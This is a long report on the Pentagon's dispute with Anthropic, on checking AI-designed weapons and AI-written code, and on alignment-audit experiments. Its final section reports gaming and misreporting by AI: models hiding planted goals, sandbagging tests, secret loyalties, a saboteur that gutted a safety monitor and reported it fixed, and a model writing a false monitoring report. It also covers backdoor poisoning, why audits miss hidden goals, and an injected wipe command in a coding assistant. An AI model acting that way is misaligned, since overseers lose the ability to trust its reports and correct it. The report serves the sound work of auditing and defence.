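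On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary and CIA director, supports the request. CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors no longer know what might count as a supply-chain risk.

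Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three reversals are weak evidence without a count of the similar rulings the court left alone. The case was still open in November. In the California litigation, the government had appealed Lin's preliminary order from March, and the Ninth Circuit had paused that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

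### Moving military work off Claude

In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff 180 days, until the start of September, to remove Anthropic's products from all Pentagon systems and networks. Lin's preliminary order of 26 March blocked the Section 3252 designation but did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude. The designation under the 2018 law stayed in force.

Civilian agencies stopped using Claude much faster than the Pentagon. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on the day of the president's order, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models within a week. Government lawyers said these agencies were choosing among optional AI models. But the Pentagon had Claude inside systems such as Maven, which it was using in the war with Iran. Hegseth's announcement therefore required Anthropic to keep supplying the military for up to six months, and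 Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition.

Contractors also had to work out what to remove. Some sold the government products that included Claude, while others had only used it to build their products. If a contractor wrote part of a logistics program with Claude's help, deleting Claude from its computers would leave that code in place. Rewriting the code would be expensive and might introduce new faults. Trade associations told Lin that their members faced a "compliance crisis" over such work and had no clear guidance. They reported terminated contracts and said members would have to re-engineer what they sold to the government.

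The Pentagon does not appear to have published what the change cost it. Anthropic estimated that, if the bans took full effect, it would lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. It made this estimate in a lawsuit where a larger loss helped its case, though the government did not rebut it.

It is also unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude, but government lawyers told Lin during the summer that Anthropic's federal contracts had not been terminated.

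Replacing Claude also means testing its successor on every task, and staff have to learn the new model's typical mistakes. A short deadline makes it tempting to skip this work, and the Pentagon could then replace a hypothetical risk of sabotage with a larger risk of ordinary error.

The Pentagon now has eight other suppliers on its classified networks, but a contract with one of them is useful in an emergency only if someone has already tested its model on the same work. For its most important uses, the Pentagon could run a second model on a sample of real tasks each month and record both models' errors, so that it knows what it would lose by switching.

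### Who should set the limits

The government argues that elected leaders and the law should decide how the military uses AI. One argument for this is that voters can remove a president but not Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, makes the case more calmly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects that a supplier creates uncertainty for the military if it keeps control over lawful uses of a system that missions depend on.

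The best reply is that a model can perform badly at a lawful use. No law limits how often an autonomous weapon may attack the wrong target, and the Pentagon's directive specifies only "acceptable levels" of failure. If the government alone sets the limits, it needs testers who can discover what a model does badly, but Hegseth had cut the staff of the office that oversees operational testing. The law can also lag behind the technology, as Amodei argued about surveillance.

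Anthropic holds that developers know things about a model that its users don't. In January Amodei told the Pentagon that the company's proposals came from its understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that it wasn't second-guessing military expertise. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) states that the Pentagon may choose its own contractors and negotiate its own terms.

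But outsiders have no good way to check a developer's judgment or distinguish it from the developer's values. Anthropic also argued that giving up the limits would contradict its founding purpose. An official who heard both arguments could reasonably wonder whether the company would ever lift its limit on autonomous warfare, however reliable Claude became. And if eight suppliers each set their own limits, officers would have to remember what they may use each model for.

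A supplier's limits come closer to a veto the harder it is for the military to go elsewhere. When the Pentagon had a tested alternative, Anthropic would only have lost a sale by refusing. Without one, Anthropic's refusal could keep a lawful capability from the military, even though voters had not chosen the company to make that decision.

Independent testing could settle the disagreement about autonomous warfare. The two sides could agree in advance on a maximum failure rate for a particular task, and Anthropic would have to lift its restriction on that task once independent testers found that Claude met the standard. Testing could not settle the disagreement about surveillance, because Anthropic would object to a model watching every American even if it made no errors. Congress is better placed than either side to decide whether the government may conduct such surveillance.

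## AI in the design of weapons and military software

The central question in the Anthropic case was whether the Pentagon could trust a model that nobody can fully inspect. A buyer doesn't always need to answer that question, because when a model designs a part or writes a program, engineers can sometimes check the part or program instead of the model.

### Checking the work or trusting the maker

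If people can check a design without relying on the AI that made it, the AI's intentions matter much less. Suppose an engineer asks a model for two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051, and it answers 83 and 97. The engineer can confirm this with a pencil in a minute, and the answer is just as good if the model meant harm. Checking is harder at the invented army headquarters, where an officer would have to read all four hundred field reports to find out whether the tool left something out of a summary. The army bought the tool to avoid that work. An officer without time for it has to trust the tool, and therefore needs to know its goals.

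Most weapons and military software fall between these extremes. Engineers can fire a missile on a test range, simulate its flight with their own software, read its code, or prove mathematically that the code meets its specification. Each check covers only some of what could go wrong, and engineers have to take the rest on trust.

### Announced plans and demonstrated uses

Open Arsenal is one of the seven projects in the Pentagon's January strategy. The Department of War says its aim is "turning intel into weapons in hours not years". The intel is technical analysis of threats and foreign military equipment, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*. For example, analysts might take apart a captured drone in the morning and have AI write a program for jamming it by the evening. Hours are plausible for a program or a change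 of settings, but not for a new missile, which has to be manufactured. The Pentagon's Chief Digital & Artificial Intelligence Office lists the project on its website with the same aim and no results, so as far as the public can tell, it is still a plan.

The Department of Energy, which is responsible for American nuclear warheads, has published more. President Trump launched its Genesis Mission in November 2025 to link the national laboratories' supercomputers, experiments and data through AI. In February 2026 the department published 26 challenges for the mission (Nuclear News, *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security*, 2026). Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* counts seven on nuclear weapons and national security. A challenge on materials for "strategic deterrence", including plutonium, is arguably an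 eighth.

The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* promises "a revolution in weapons design and production". AI agents would invent and test ways of purifying plutonium and pass only the best to scientists, reducing months of work to days. Other agents would automate safety analyses. The department also expects to need fewer physical tests. Brandon Williams heads the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that designs and makes warheads. In *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, Williams (2026) writes that Genesis "will be used to improve warhead designs". All these statements are about future uses of AI.

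Since August 2025, OpenAI's o3 model has run on Venado, a classified supercomputer at Los Alamos that also serves the other two weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) listed the ageing of plutonium among the subjects for research on the machine. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* quotes Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, as saying "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it". Scientists evidently find the model useful, but the laboratory has not published how often it is right. In *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories*, OpenAI promised to review nuclear uses selectively and have its security-cleared researchers advise on safety, but checking the model's answers is still up to the scientists.

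Nuclear Engineering International's *AI speeds up fusion target design* describes how a language model at Livermore turned a hand-drawn sketch of a fusion capsule into thousands of simulations and a new design. The NNSA's computing programme pays for this work, though the capsule is for fusion experiments, not weapons. The public record does not appear to show that AI has designed any part of a stockpiled warhead.

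### The Aires Tide test vehicle

The laboratories have given the most detail about Aires Tide, a cone-shaped vehicle for measuring the heat and vibration that a nuclear weapon would meet on its way to a target. NNSA (2026) calls it the first tangible demonstration of Genesis. Engineers connected an AI model to their simulation programs and could then ask it for, say, a structure that held the payload in place without letting it overheat. The AI ran simulations, compared the results and offered several options, as Sandia's Daniel Turner explained in SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering*.

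The NNSA reports that developing the vehicle was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster than with traditional manufacturing. The dates in Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* suggest that it took five months instead of about two years, which is only about five times faster. It's also unclear how much of the saving came from AI and how much from 3D printing, which produced the whole structure in under six days.

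As an example of checking an AI's work, Aires Tide is fairly reassuring. The AI's options came with results from engineering simulations, and the team went on to test in wind tunnels and drop two vehicles from a balloon at 32,000 feet. But these were smaller versions of the 11-foot vehicle. Even without air resistance, a fall from that height reaches only

√(2 × 9.8 m/s² × 9,750 m) ≈ 437 metres per second

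whereas a long-range missile's warhead re-enters the atmosphere at about 7,000. The drops therefore tested balance, controls and sensors, but hardly tested resistance to heat. Two successes are also very few. By the formula for failure-free trials, they rule out only a failure rate above 78% with 95% confidence, because (1 − 0.78)² ≈ 0.05. This is good enough for what Sandia calls a concept demonstrator. It would be nowhere near enough for a weapon.

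### Warheads that nobody can detonate

The United States has not tested a nuclear explosive since 1992, so engineers can't test a changed warhead by detonating it. Scientists take high-speed X-ray films of imploding mock materials and use simulations to study what the films can't show. They can compare the simulations with data from more than 1,000 earlier explosions. Grider told Vox that scientists can give a simulated weapon a defect and "blow it up 1000 different ways".

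Simulation is most reliable for warheads that resemble the ones tested before 1992. It becomes less reliable when an AI searches thousands of new designs, even if the AI has no bad intentions. Suppose 1,000 designs are equally good, and the simulation's score for each has a random error with a standard deviation of 5%. The highest-scoring design will appear about 16% better than average, only because the simulation overrated it most. Engineers can catch this error by checking that design with a second program that makes different errors.

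Los Alamos and Livermore have long reviewed each other's warheads. But the Venado supercomputer serves both laboratories, and if scientists at both use the same model to set up simulations and interpret the results, reviewers may repeat the model's mistakes instead of catching them. To reduce this risk, one laboratory could do its reviews without the model or with one from another company.

Some of the Genesis plans could make checks less independent. The Department of Energy wants an "AI-integrated Certification Environment" to replace much paperwork, and a system that automatically assembles the evidence for approving new materials. NNSA has also asked industry for ideas on "self-improving AI models", which would need new checks after each improvement. The department also wants human approval, audit logs and "verification and testing harnesses for AI outputs". There is a good argument for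 fewer tests, because sensors that monitor every part during production could find flaws that testing a sample would miss.

If one AI system designs a material, chooses the experiments and selects the evidence, the people who approve the material see only what the system passes on. Scientists could guard against this by testing a random sample of the rejected options. They could also withhold some old test results from the AI's data and check whether it predicts them.

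### The Pentagon's rules for AI-written code

Software should be easier to check than a warhead, because testers can read a program and run it as often as they like. The share of developers in general who use AI assistants rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024, according to a survey cited in the National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025).

The Department of War's rules in *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), which took effect on 8 September, class AI-written code as "unverified input". A person must approve any AI-written change to a function critical to security or safety, and developers remain accountable for the result. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, takes this to mean that staff could face consequences if something goes wrong.

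Teams must also record which models they used to write or test software, to help them find the affected code if a model turns out to be faulty. Coding tools can be dangerous. In July 2025 an attacker inserted an instruction to wipe users' systems into Amazon's coding assistant, which had more than 964,000 installations. Only an error in the attacker's code prevented damage, according to an article in War on the Rocks.

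The rules have two gaps. First, they exempt research and prototype software until it enters acquisition or operational use, and by then a prototype may contain thousands of lines of code that nobody has reviewed. Second, although the rules sensibly require the same review for AI-written tests as for AI-written code, the section on AI doesn't require different people or models to write the code and the tests.

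### Whether human review keeps pace

Generative AI shifts the role of developers "from creators to reviewers", according to the Pentagon's software guidance on code.mil. This can create a lot of review work. If a team writes 1,000 lines a day and a careful reviewer reads 200 lines an hour, review takes five hours a day. If AI multiplies the team's output by ten, review takes 50 hours a day, enough full-time work for six people.

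Leroy Mrozowski, who leads software modernisation at the Navy's weapons centre in Dahlgren, Virginia, said his teams reject about 70% of AI-written code before it reaches production, according to GovCIO Media's *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer*. Kevin Walsh of the GAO likes this measure, because a team that accepts everything will end up with "some ugly code".

A high rejection rate suggests that people are reading the code, but it doesn't show what they miss. Suppose an AI submits 1,000 changes, of which 720 are faulty. Reviewers catch 95% of the faulty ones, or 684, and wrongly reject 16 good ones. They have rejected 70% of the changes, the same share as at Dahlgren, but 36 of the 300 they accepted (12%) are faulty. Managers could measure the share of faults that reviewers miss by adding known faults to the code and counting how many they find.

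Kurt Jarvis, a technology chief in the Air Force's software directorate, said he had kept the same quality checks and was running them faster and more often. Automatic checks can be sped up this way, but people can't read code ten times faster with the same care. Walsh said, "I don't know that oversight is keeping pace." These are remarks by a few officials, and the Pentagon doesn't seem to have published how many faults in AI-written code get through review.

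### Proof and the helicopter

Formal verification can replace some of this reading. It is a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification for every possible input, not just those a test tries. A fairly small program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from the ones before, so the proof can be trusted even if an AI that meant harm wrote it.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested formally verified software on real aircraft in a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems, which began in 2012. Engineers rebuilt software for a small quadcopter and for Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. The helicopter's mission computer ran seL4, a kernel, or core program, that controls what other programs may do and which memory they may use. seL4's developers had proved that its code meets its specification and isolates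 programs from one another.

In 2015 DARPA gave a team of hackers six weeks and access to one part of the Little Bird helicopter's computer system, but they could not take over the rest, Kevin Hartnett reported in *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* (2016). *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (2018), by Gerwin Klein and colleagues who had worked on seL4, describes how the helicopter flew safely in February 2017 while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer. The flight was a demonstration on an experimental aircraft, not routine service.

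The helicopter was safe even though nobody had shown that the camera software was trustworthy. The proof covered the barriers between programs, so one program could fail or turn hostile without bringing down the aircraft. The Pentagon could confine AI-written programs in the same way. Another article in War on the Rocks proposes isolated environments in which new programs can read live mission data but not change it.

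Proofs have taken a lot of work. The one for seL4 took about 20 person-years for some 9,000 lines of code, though AI could do much of that work now. Proofs also depend on assumptions, such as that the processor works as described. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a flaw in most modern processors that can let one program extract another's secret data through tiny differences in timing. The seL4 proof did not cover this kind of leak, or show that the helicopter would fly to the right place.

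### A guidance program written by AI

Suppose the Army asks an AI to write guidance software for a missile whose fins must never turn more than 20 degrees. One part of the program takes the heading error e, the angle between the missile's course and the direction of the target, and multiplies it by a constant k to get a fin angle. It then limits the result:

- if k × e is above 20, the output is 20;
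- if k × e is below −20, the output is −20;
- otherwise, the output is k × e.

The specification requires the output to stay between −20 and 20. A busy reviewer would probably approve this code at a glance. To prove it correct, the AI has to consider each line in turn. The first two lines are easy, since they output exactly 20 and −20. On the third line, k × e is neither above 20 nor below −20, so it seems it must lie between them.

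The proof checker would reject that last step. Computers have a special value called "not a number", for results such as zero divided by zero, which is not above 20, below −20 or in between. If a faulty sensor produced this value, the program would send it straight to the fins. Once the AI adds a line to handle this case, the proof succeeds for every possible input. Testers could not try every input, because three 32-bit sensor readings have 2⁹⁶ combinations, which would take about 2.5 million billion years to test at a million a second.

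The Army now knows that the program will never command the fins to turn too far, but it doesn't know whether the missile will hit the right target. The specification doesn't require e to be correct. The target's coordinates may be out of date, as the records were at Minab, or in the wrong units.

People also leave things out of specifications because they seem too obvious to mention. In February 1991 a Patriot battery in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers. The GAO found that a small timing error in the software had grown to a third of a second after 100 hours of continuous running. The Army had not expected batteries to run that long without a restart. Engineers could have correctly proved that the software worked for a few hours at a time, but the proof would not have applied to a battery that had been running for 100 hours.

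Omissions are harder to find if the AI also writes the specification and the tests. Suppose the Army wants the missile to turn towards empty ground if it has no reliable satellite navigation for two seconds. The AI writes a specification that requires this turn once a "signal lost" flag has been on for two seconds. Its program switches the flag on when the signal disappears, but not when an enemy replaces the signal with a false one. The proof that the program meets the specification is still valid, and the missile turns in every test because the AI's tests switch the flag on directly. An officer who compares the code, proof and tests sees that they agree, because all three leave out the false signal.

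If the AI misreads one requirement in 50, and independent testers catch nine in ten of those mistakes, one requirement in 500 will still be wrong. If the AI writes the tests itself and bases them on the same misreadings, close to one in 50 will still be wrong. The AI could do this by accident, or on purpose if it has a hidden goal.

The Army's best protection is to have people write the specification, which can be much shorter than the program. A separate team that hasn't seen the AI's tests should then try to make a missile without a warhead fail by sending it false navigation signals. The AI can still write the code and the proof that it meets the specification, because the proof checker will catch mistakes in either, whether or not they were deliberate.

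## Experiments in finding a model's hidden goals

When an AI's work takes too much effort to check directly, as with intelligence summaries, a buyer has to examine the model itself. In an audit, people who did not train the model investigate the finished version for hidden behaviour or goals. To learn how well audits work, researchers plant a goal in a model and ask other people to find it.

### A model that played to its grader

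In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known experiment of this kind, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. It builds on a common weakness in training with reward models, which developers often use because people can't rate every answer. A reward model is a second AI model that scores answers as human raters would. It may give high scores for things that people don't care about, and the model in training can learn to exploit this.

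Marks and colleagues made up biases for a reward model, gave another model the goal of exploiting them and trained it to hide that goal. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds the experiment with a publicly available model and describes several of the biases. The reward model supposedly gave higher scores to responses that added chocolate to recipes, used needless decimal places or recommended films. In one conversation, the model in the replication explained photosynthesis and then recommended two documentaries.

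The rebuilt model first read invented documents describing 52 biases. The researchers then rewarded it for exploiting all but five of them, and it exploited those five as well. A model that had only picked up rewarded habits would probably not have done so, so this is good evidence of a goal that extends to untested situations. One of the invented biases was that the reward model gave very low scores to any answer admitting that flaws in training might affect the model's behaviour, so keeping quiet about such flaws served the same goal.

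The model resembles the invented army tool that pleases its reader, except that it also hides its goal. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the original model without knowing its goal, and three found it. This was encouraging because it showed that auditors could find a goal that a model had been trained to hide. But three successes in four attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere between 19% and 99%. The teams also investigated only a model with a hidden goal, so the experiment did not measure how often they would wrongly report one in a sound model.

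### Questioning the model

The easiest method is to ask the model about its goals. Before it was trained to conceal its goal, the rebuilt model readily explained its odd habits and named the biases behind them. After that training, it described the same habits as a matter of style. An automated interrogator almost never got it to reveal the goal, even when the interrogator already had that information.

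Auditors can try to get around this training, which mostly covers what the model writes as an assistant. They can have it write the user's next message instead, or continue a third-person text about an assistant that behaves strangely. Marks and colleagues found revealing text in 1.2% of the messages their model wrote as a user and in 11.4% of its third-person continuations. Low rates like these can be enough, because an auditor can collect samples by the thousand. With 200 user messages, the chance of at least one leak is

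1 − (1 − 0.012)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.91

The auditor would still have to recognise the leak among 200 messages. Both techniques also failed almost completely on the rebuilt model. Their success seems to depend on details of the concealment training, which a buyer wouldn't know.

### Searching the training data

An auditor who notices chocolate in an unlikely recipe can search the training data for an explanation. A semantic search finds passages by meaning, so a query about AI models and chocolate could turn up a document that describes the bias in different words and lists other biases. In July 2025 Anthropic had AI programs replay the auditing game. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* identifies this kind of search and tools for inspecting the model's internal workings as the two keys to winning.

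An auditor can search the data only if the supplier hands them over, and searching works best when the data describe the goal in words. In the invented headquarters, no document would state that the tool pleases its reader. The auditor would need the officers' ratings and have to think of comparing the scores for welcome and unwelcome summaries.

### Reading internal features

As a language model reads, it represents each word or word fragment as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because the model uses it in representing many different concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to rewrite the whole list, x, as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

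x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed pattern of activations, called a feature, and each f is the strength of that feature at this point in the text. Training keeps the difference between x and the sum small while penalising large values of f, so nearly every f ends up at zero. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages in which it is strong, and they can test the label by changing the feature's strength. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* describes how Anthropic boosted a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude, which then mentioned the bridge even when it was irrelevant.

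In the replication, Sheshadri and colleagues looked at the 20 strongest features across the model's training conversations. One was active when the model put a country's population in brackets, added decimal places, recommended a film or urged people to vote. These habits have little in common except that the imaginary reward model would score them highly, so the shared feature is a good clue that they have the same cause.

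An auditor could easily have missed it, though. Before the researchers planted the goal, the same feature responded mostly to chemistry and other technical text, so a label based on the original model would have been misleading. The researchers also knew what they were looking for, and they say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped an auditor who did not.

### What automated auditors find

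People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Researchers can run an AI auditor on the same game many times, starting fresh each time, and measure how often it succeeds. Anthropic's AI auditor won the game designed by Marks and colleagues in 13% of its attempts. It tended to fixate on its first idea. When Anthropic ran many copies and had another program combine their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Ten independent attempts at 13% each would include at least one success 75% of the time, so probably either the copies tended to miss the same things or the combining program failed to identify the right answer. Anthropic also developed the auditor on this game, so its success rates may be higher than they would be on a new one.

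AuditBench is a much broader test. Its 56 models each have one of 14 planted behaviours and were trained not to confess it. The AI auditor, a small Claude model, identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with its target, and in 58.0% when it also had the best extra tool. That tool has a helper model write many varied openings, which the target continues as plain text instead of answering as an assistant.

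Tools for inspecting a model's internals did less well. They helped on the easier models but on average made results worse on the models with the strongest training against confession. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, though for one group of models with a hidden hostility to AI regulation, they raised the auditor's successes from one to eight out of 16 runs. Adjusting a model's activations to make its answers more honest cut the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because models often confessed to faults they didn't have.

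One of the planted behaviours was a secret loyalty, a slight preference for Russia's interests in discussions of policy. Sheshadri and colleagues found that ordinary conversation often failed to reveal it at all, whereas the auditor easily spotted models that flattered every user, a behaviour that would worry a government less.

Even the 58% overstates the auditor's success, because it had ten guesses and needed only one to be right. A buyer wouldn't know which of its ten suspicions was correct and would have to investigate them all. Stronger auditors than the small Claude model were available by late 2026, and they might use the tools better. But the targets were also older and less capable than the models governments now buy, so it's hard to say whether auditors or targets have improved more.

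### Telling saboteurs from sound models

A useful audit must also clear models that have nothing to hide. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind test in January 2026 in which an auditor at Anthropic received five models, three trained to sabotage the company's work and two that were not. An AI auditor first produced about 2,100 test conversations. In one, it asked a model to repair a crashing program that watched for dangerous AI behaviour. The model emptied the program's lists of things to look for and reported that the problem was fixed.

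The human auditor identified all five models correctly within two hours. The AI auditor's reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The AI auditor had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but lost it when summarising thousands of conversations, many of which contained minor misbehaviour. An overnight summary of four hundred field reports could leave out the three that matter in the same way.

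These saboteurs had no training in avoiding detection. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a harder test with models that had such training. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during tests. A military that tests such a model could underestimate its abilities, in hacking for example, and give it too few safeguards. One team prepared two sandbagging models and three sound ones, some of which had harmless but suspicious habits such as overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 working hours to tell them apart.

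The auditors judged one of the five models correctly. They wrongly flagged all three sound models, and the only model they considered fit to deploy was a sandbagger. The team then received another 80 hours and permission to train the models further, and judged two of the five correctly. Simple detectors that look for signs of deception in a model's activations did somewhat better than conversing with the models, but the double negatives triggered them too.

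The extra training was better at restoring hidden abilities than at detecting sandbagging. Training on a single correct worked example restored the sandbagging models' full performance on a task. It sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding abilities. A buyer who mainly wants to know a model's full abilities could apply this training to every model without first deciding which ones to suspect. Taylor and colleagues warn that the training may work less well on a model that sandbags to pursue its own goals.

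### How much a clean audit is worth

The value of an audit depends on how often it catches compromised models, how often it wrongly flags sound ones, and how common compromised models are. Suppose 1% of models are compromised, and an audit catches 70% of those and flags 5% of sound models. Of 10,000 models, 100 are compromised and 9,900 are sound. The audit catches 70 of the compromised models and misses 30. It flags 495 sound models and clears 9,405.

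Risk after a clean result: 30 ÷ (30 + 9,405) ≈ 0.3%

Chance that an alarm is right: 70 ÷ (70 + 495) ≈ 12%

So seven in eight alarms are false, even though the audit is right about 95% of sound models. An alarm should lead to a longer investigation, because an official who rejected every flagged model would mostly reject sound ones, and one who got used to false alarms might ignore a real one.

The results change a lot with the starting risk, which nobody knows:

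| Compromised before the audit | Risk after a clean result | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.03% | 1.4% |
| 1% | 0.3% | 12% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 61% |

In each row, a clean result cuts the risk by about two-thirds. If the Pentagon's audit of its Anthropic technology was this good and found nothing, it should have reduced officials' suspicion by about the same proportion, however suspicious they were at the start.

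If the audits' mistakes were independent, four clean results would reduce a 1% risk to about one in 10,000. But if all four auditors use the same methods, they will tend to miss the same 30% of cases, and the later audits will add very little. It would be better to have one team question the model, another search its training data and another inspect its activations.

The 70% and 5% are only illustrations, and the experiments are far from establishing real values. Treutlein and colleagues' auditor caught all three saboteurs, which is consistent with a true catch rate as low as 37%. AuditBench has far more models, but all of them have a planted behaviour, so it can't be used to measure the false alarm rate. If that rate is near 5%, researchers would need to audit about 450 sound models to measure it to within two percentage points.

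### Secret loyalties, backdoors and unplanted goals

A secret loyalty is a model's hidden disposition to advance one person's or group's interests while appearing to work normally. Suppose someone has tampered with the tool that summarizes reports for army headquarters. An ordinary backdoor might make it leave out tank sightings whenever a report contains a certain code word. If the tool instead had a secret loyalty to a particular general, it might play down that general's failures and make rivals look careless without anyone supplying a code word, in whatever way suited the day's reports.

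In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) regard such loyalties as the most serious long-term threat of this kind, because a capable model could adapt its behaviour to avoid detection. They thought models at the time could not yet scheme on someone's behalf but might soon be able to. Simple backdoors were already feasible.

A goal that arises by accident in training, such as pleasing the reader, differs from both because nobody chose it and it may serve nobody's interests. When someone plants a loyalty, investigators can consider who had a motive and look for traces the person may have left in access logs or altered data. An accidental goal has no culprit, but investigators may be able to find its source in the developer's ordinary records, since nobody had a reason to hide it.

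Testers can look for a hidden loyalty by asking the model to summarise the same reports with the names changed and comparing the summaries, but they have to guess which names matter. In May 2026, Lamerton and Roger reported in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that auditors who could only converse with the test models failed to detect a loyalty to one politician when they didn't already know whom the models favoured, and usually failed even when they did.

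### Defences while a model is being made

Because audits of finished models miss so much, Banerjee and Aarne want protection to start earlier. They also want governments to monitor models in use, because they assume some compromised ones will still be deployed.

**Controlled training data.** Developers would record where each piece of data came from, store it so that nobody can change it unnoticed, and filter out suspicious material. They would also label text written by another AI model with the name of that model. Filters alone are not enough. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Frontier models can be trained on trillions of words, so even an excellent filter may miss 250 malicious documents.

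A developer can save copies of a model during training and compute a hash of each, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one parameter. A military can then compare hashes to confirm that the model on its network is the one its testers examined. Because a matching hash doesn't show that the model was sound when they examined it, investigators also need the model's training history, including the data used at each stage and the results of tests along the way.

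Saving a copy of a model at every training step would take an enormous amount of storage. One copy of a model with a trillion two-byte parameters takes two terabytes, so copies from 100,000 steps would take 200,000 terabytes. Daily copies over a hundred days would take only 200 terabytes, which is easily affordable, and would at least show on which day a suspicious change appeared.

An employee with access to the training system can do more damage than an outsider who plants documents on the internet. Banerjee and Aarne recommend requiring several people to approve data changes and model releases, and keeping logs that nobody can edit. They point out that senior executives can often override such controls. Defending against a company's leadership would therefore require someone outside the company to keep the logs or give one of the approvals.

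In an audit, developers would test the model at every stage of training, examining its internals as well as conversing with it. Banerjee and Aarne consider black-box testing alone insufficient for national security, and the experiments partly support this view. The best tools in AuditBench were black-box, but they still missed the planted behaviour in more than 40% of runs.

Banerjee and Aarne admit that all these defences are underdeveloped, and many would slow developers down, so companies may not adopt them unless large customers insist.

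### Whether planted goals resemble natural ones

Planting a goal in a model is a fair test for deliberate sabotage, because a real saboteur would plant one too. The main doubt is whether researchers with a few weeks and an old model can do this as skilfully as a foreign intelligence service. Taylor and colleagues' game had the worst results, and it is probably the closest to real sabotage because one team was trying to fool the other.

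It is much less clear how well these experiments represent goals that arise by accident. Planted goals may be easier to find because researchers usually add them in a short burst of extra training, which changes a small and fairly readable part of the model. A goal that developed over months could be spread throughout the model. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues found that detection depended heavily on how the behaviour was planted. Averaged across tools, the auditor identified 51.3% of behaviours in the easiest group of models, trained on documents describing the behaviour, but only 22.2% in the hardest group, trained on example conversations and given the stronger training against confession. An accidental goal would rarely come with documents describing it, so the lower figure may be the better guide.

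Taylor and colleagues give a reason why a model that sandbagged for its own purposes might be easier to catch than the models in their experiment. They trained their models to underperform directly, without reasoning about it. A model acting for its own purposes might have to work out when and how to underperform, and auditors could read that reasoning.

Some experiments come closer to how hidden goals might arise by accident. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on coding tasks that allowed cheating. The models that learned to cheat then misbehaved on unrelated tests, though nobody had trained them to do that. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes an effort to reproduce this result outside Anthropic. Auditing games with such models would better test whether auditors can find accidental goals, if researchers can independently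 establish what those goals are.

Audits also find misbehaviour that nobody planted. In the test at Anthropic, one of the two supposedly sound models wrote a clearly false report while monitoring other AI systems. The auditor noticed and looked for more examples of sabotage, but found no clear ones. This is evidence that the methods work on real faults, but the model displayed this fault openly, and nobody can tell how many accidental goals auditors have missed.

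### The access a government buyer would need

A military that wanted to use all these methods would need much more than a login. Its contract would have to provide:

- the model's parameters, with permission to inspect its activations and to train a copy further;
- copies from earlier in training, to show when a behaviour appeared;
- the training data and the scores used as rewards, in a form that auditors can search;
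- hashes of each version, and logs showing who changed or approved what.

The Pentagon already asks for much of this in its 2024 manual on operational testing. Removing the manual's exclusion of generative AI would extend the request to language models, but the Pentagon couldn't use the manual to force suppliers to agree.

Suppliers have good reasons to object. The parameters are a frontier developer's most valuable secret, and every additional copy is another that a spy could steal. Training data may include material the company has promised to keep private. Government auditors could instead work on the developer's premises, using their own tools and taking nothing away. They would then have to compare hashes to confirm that the model delivered is the one they examined.

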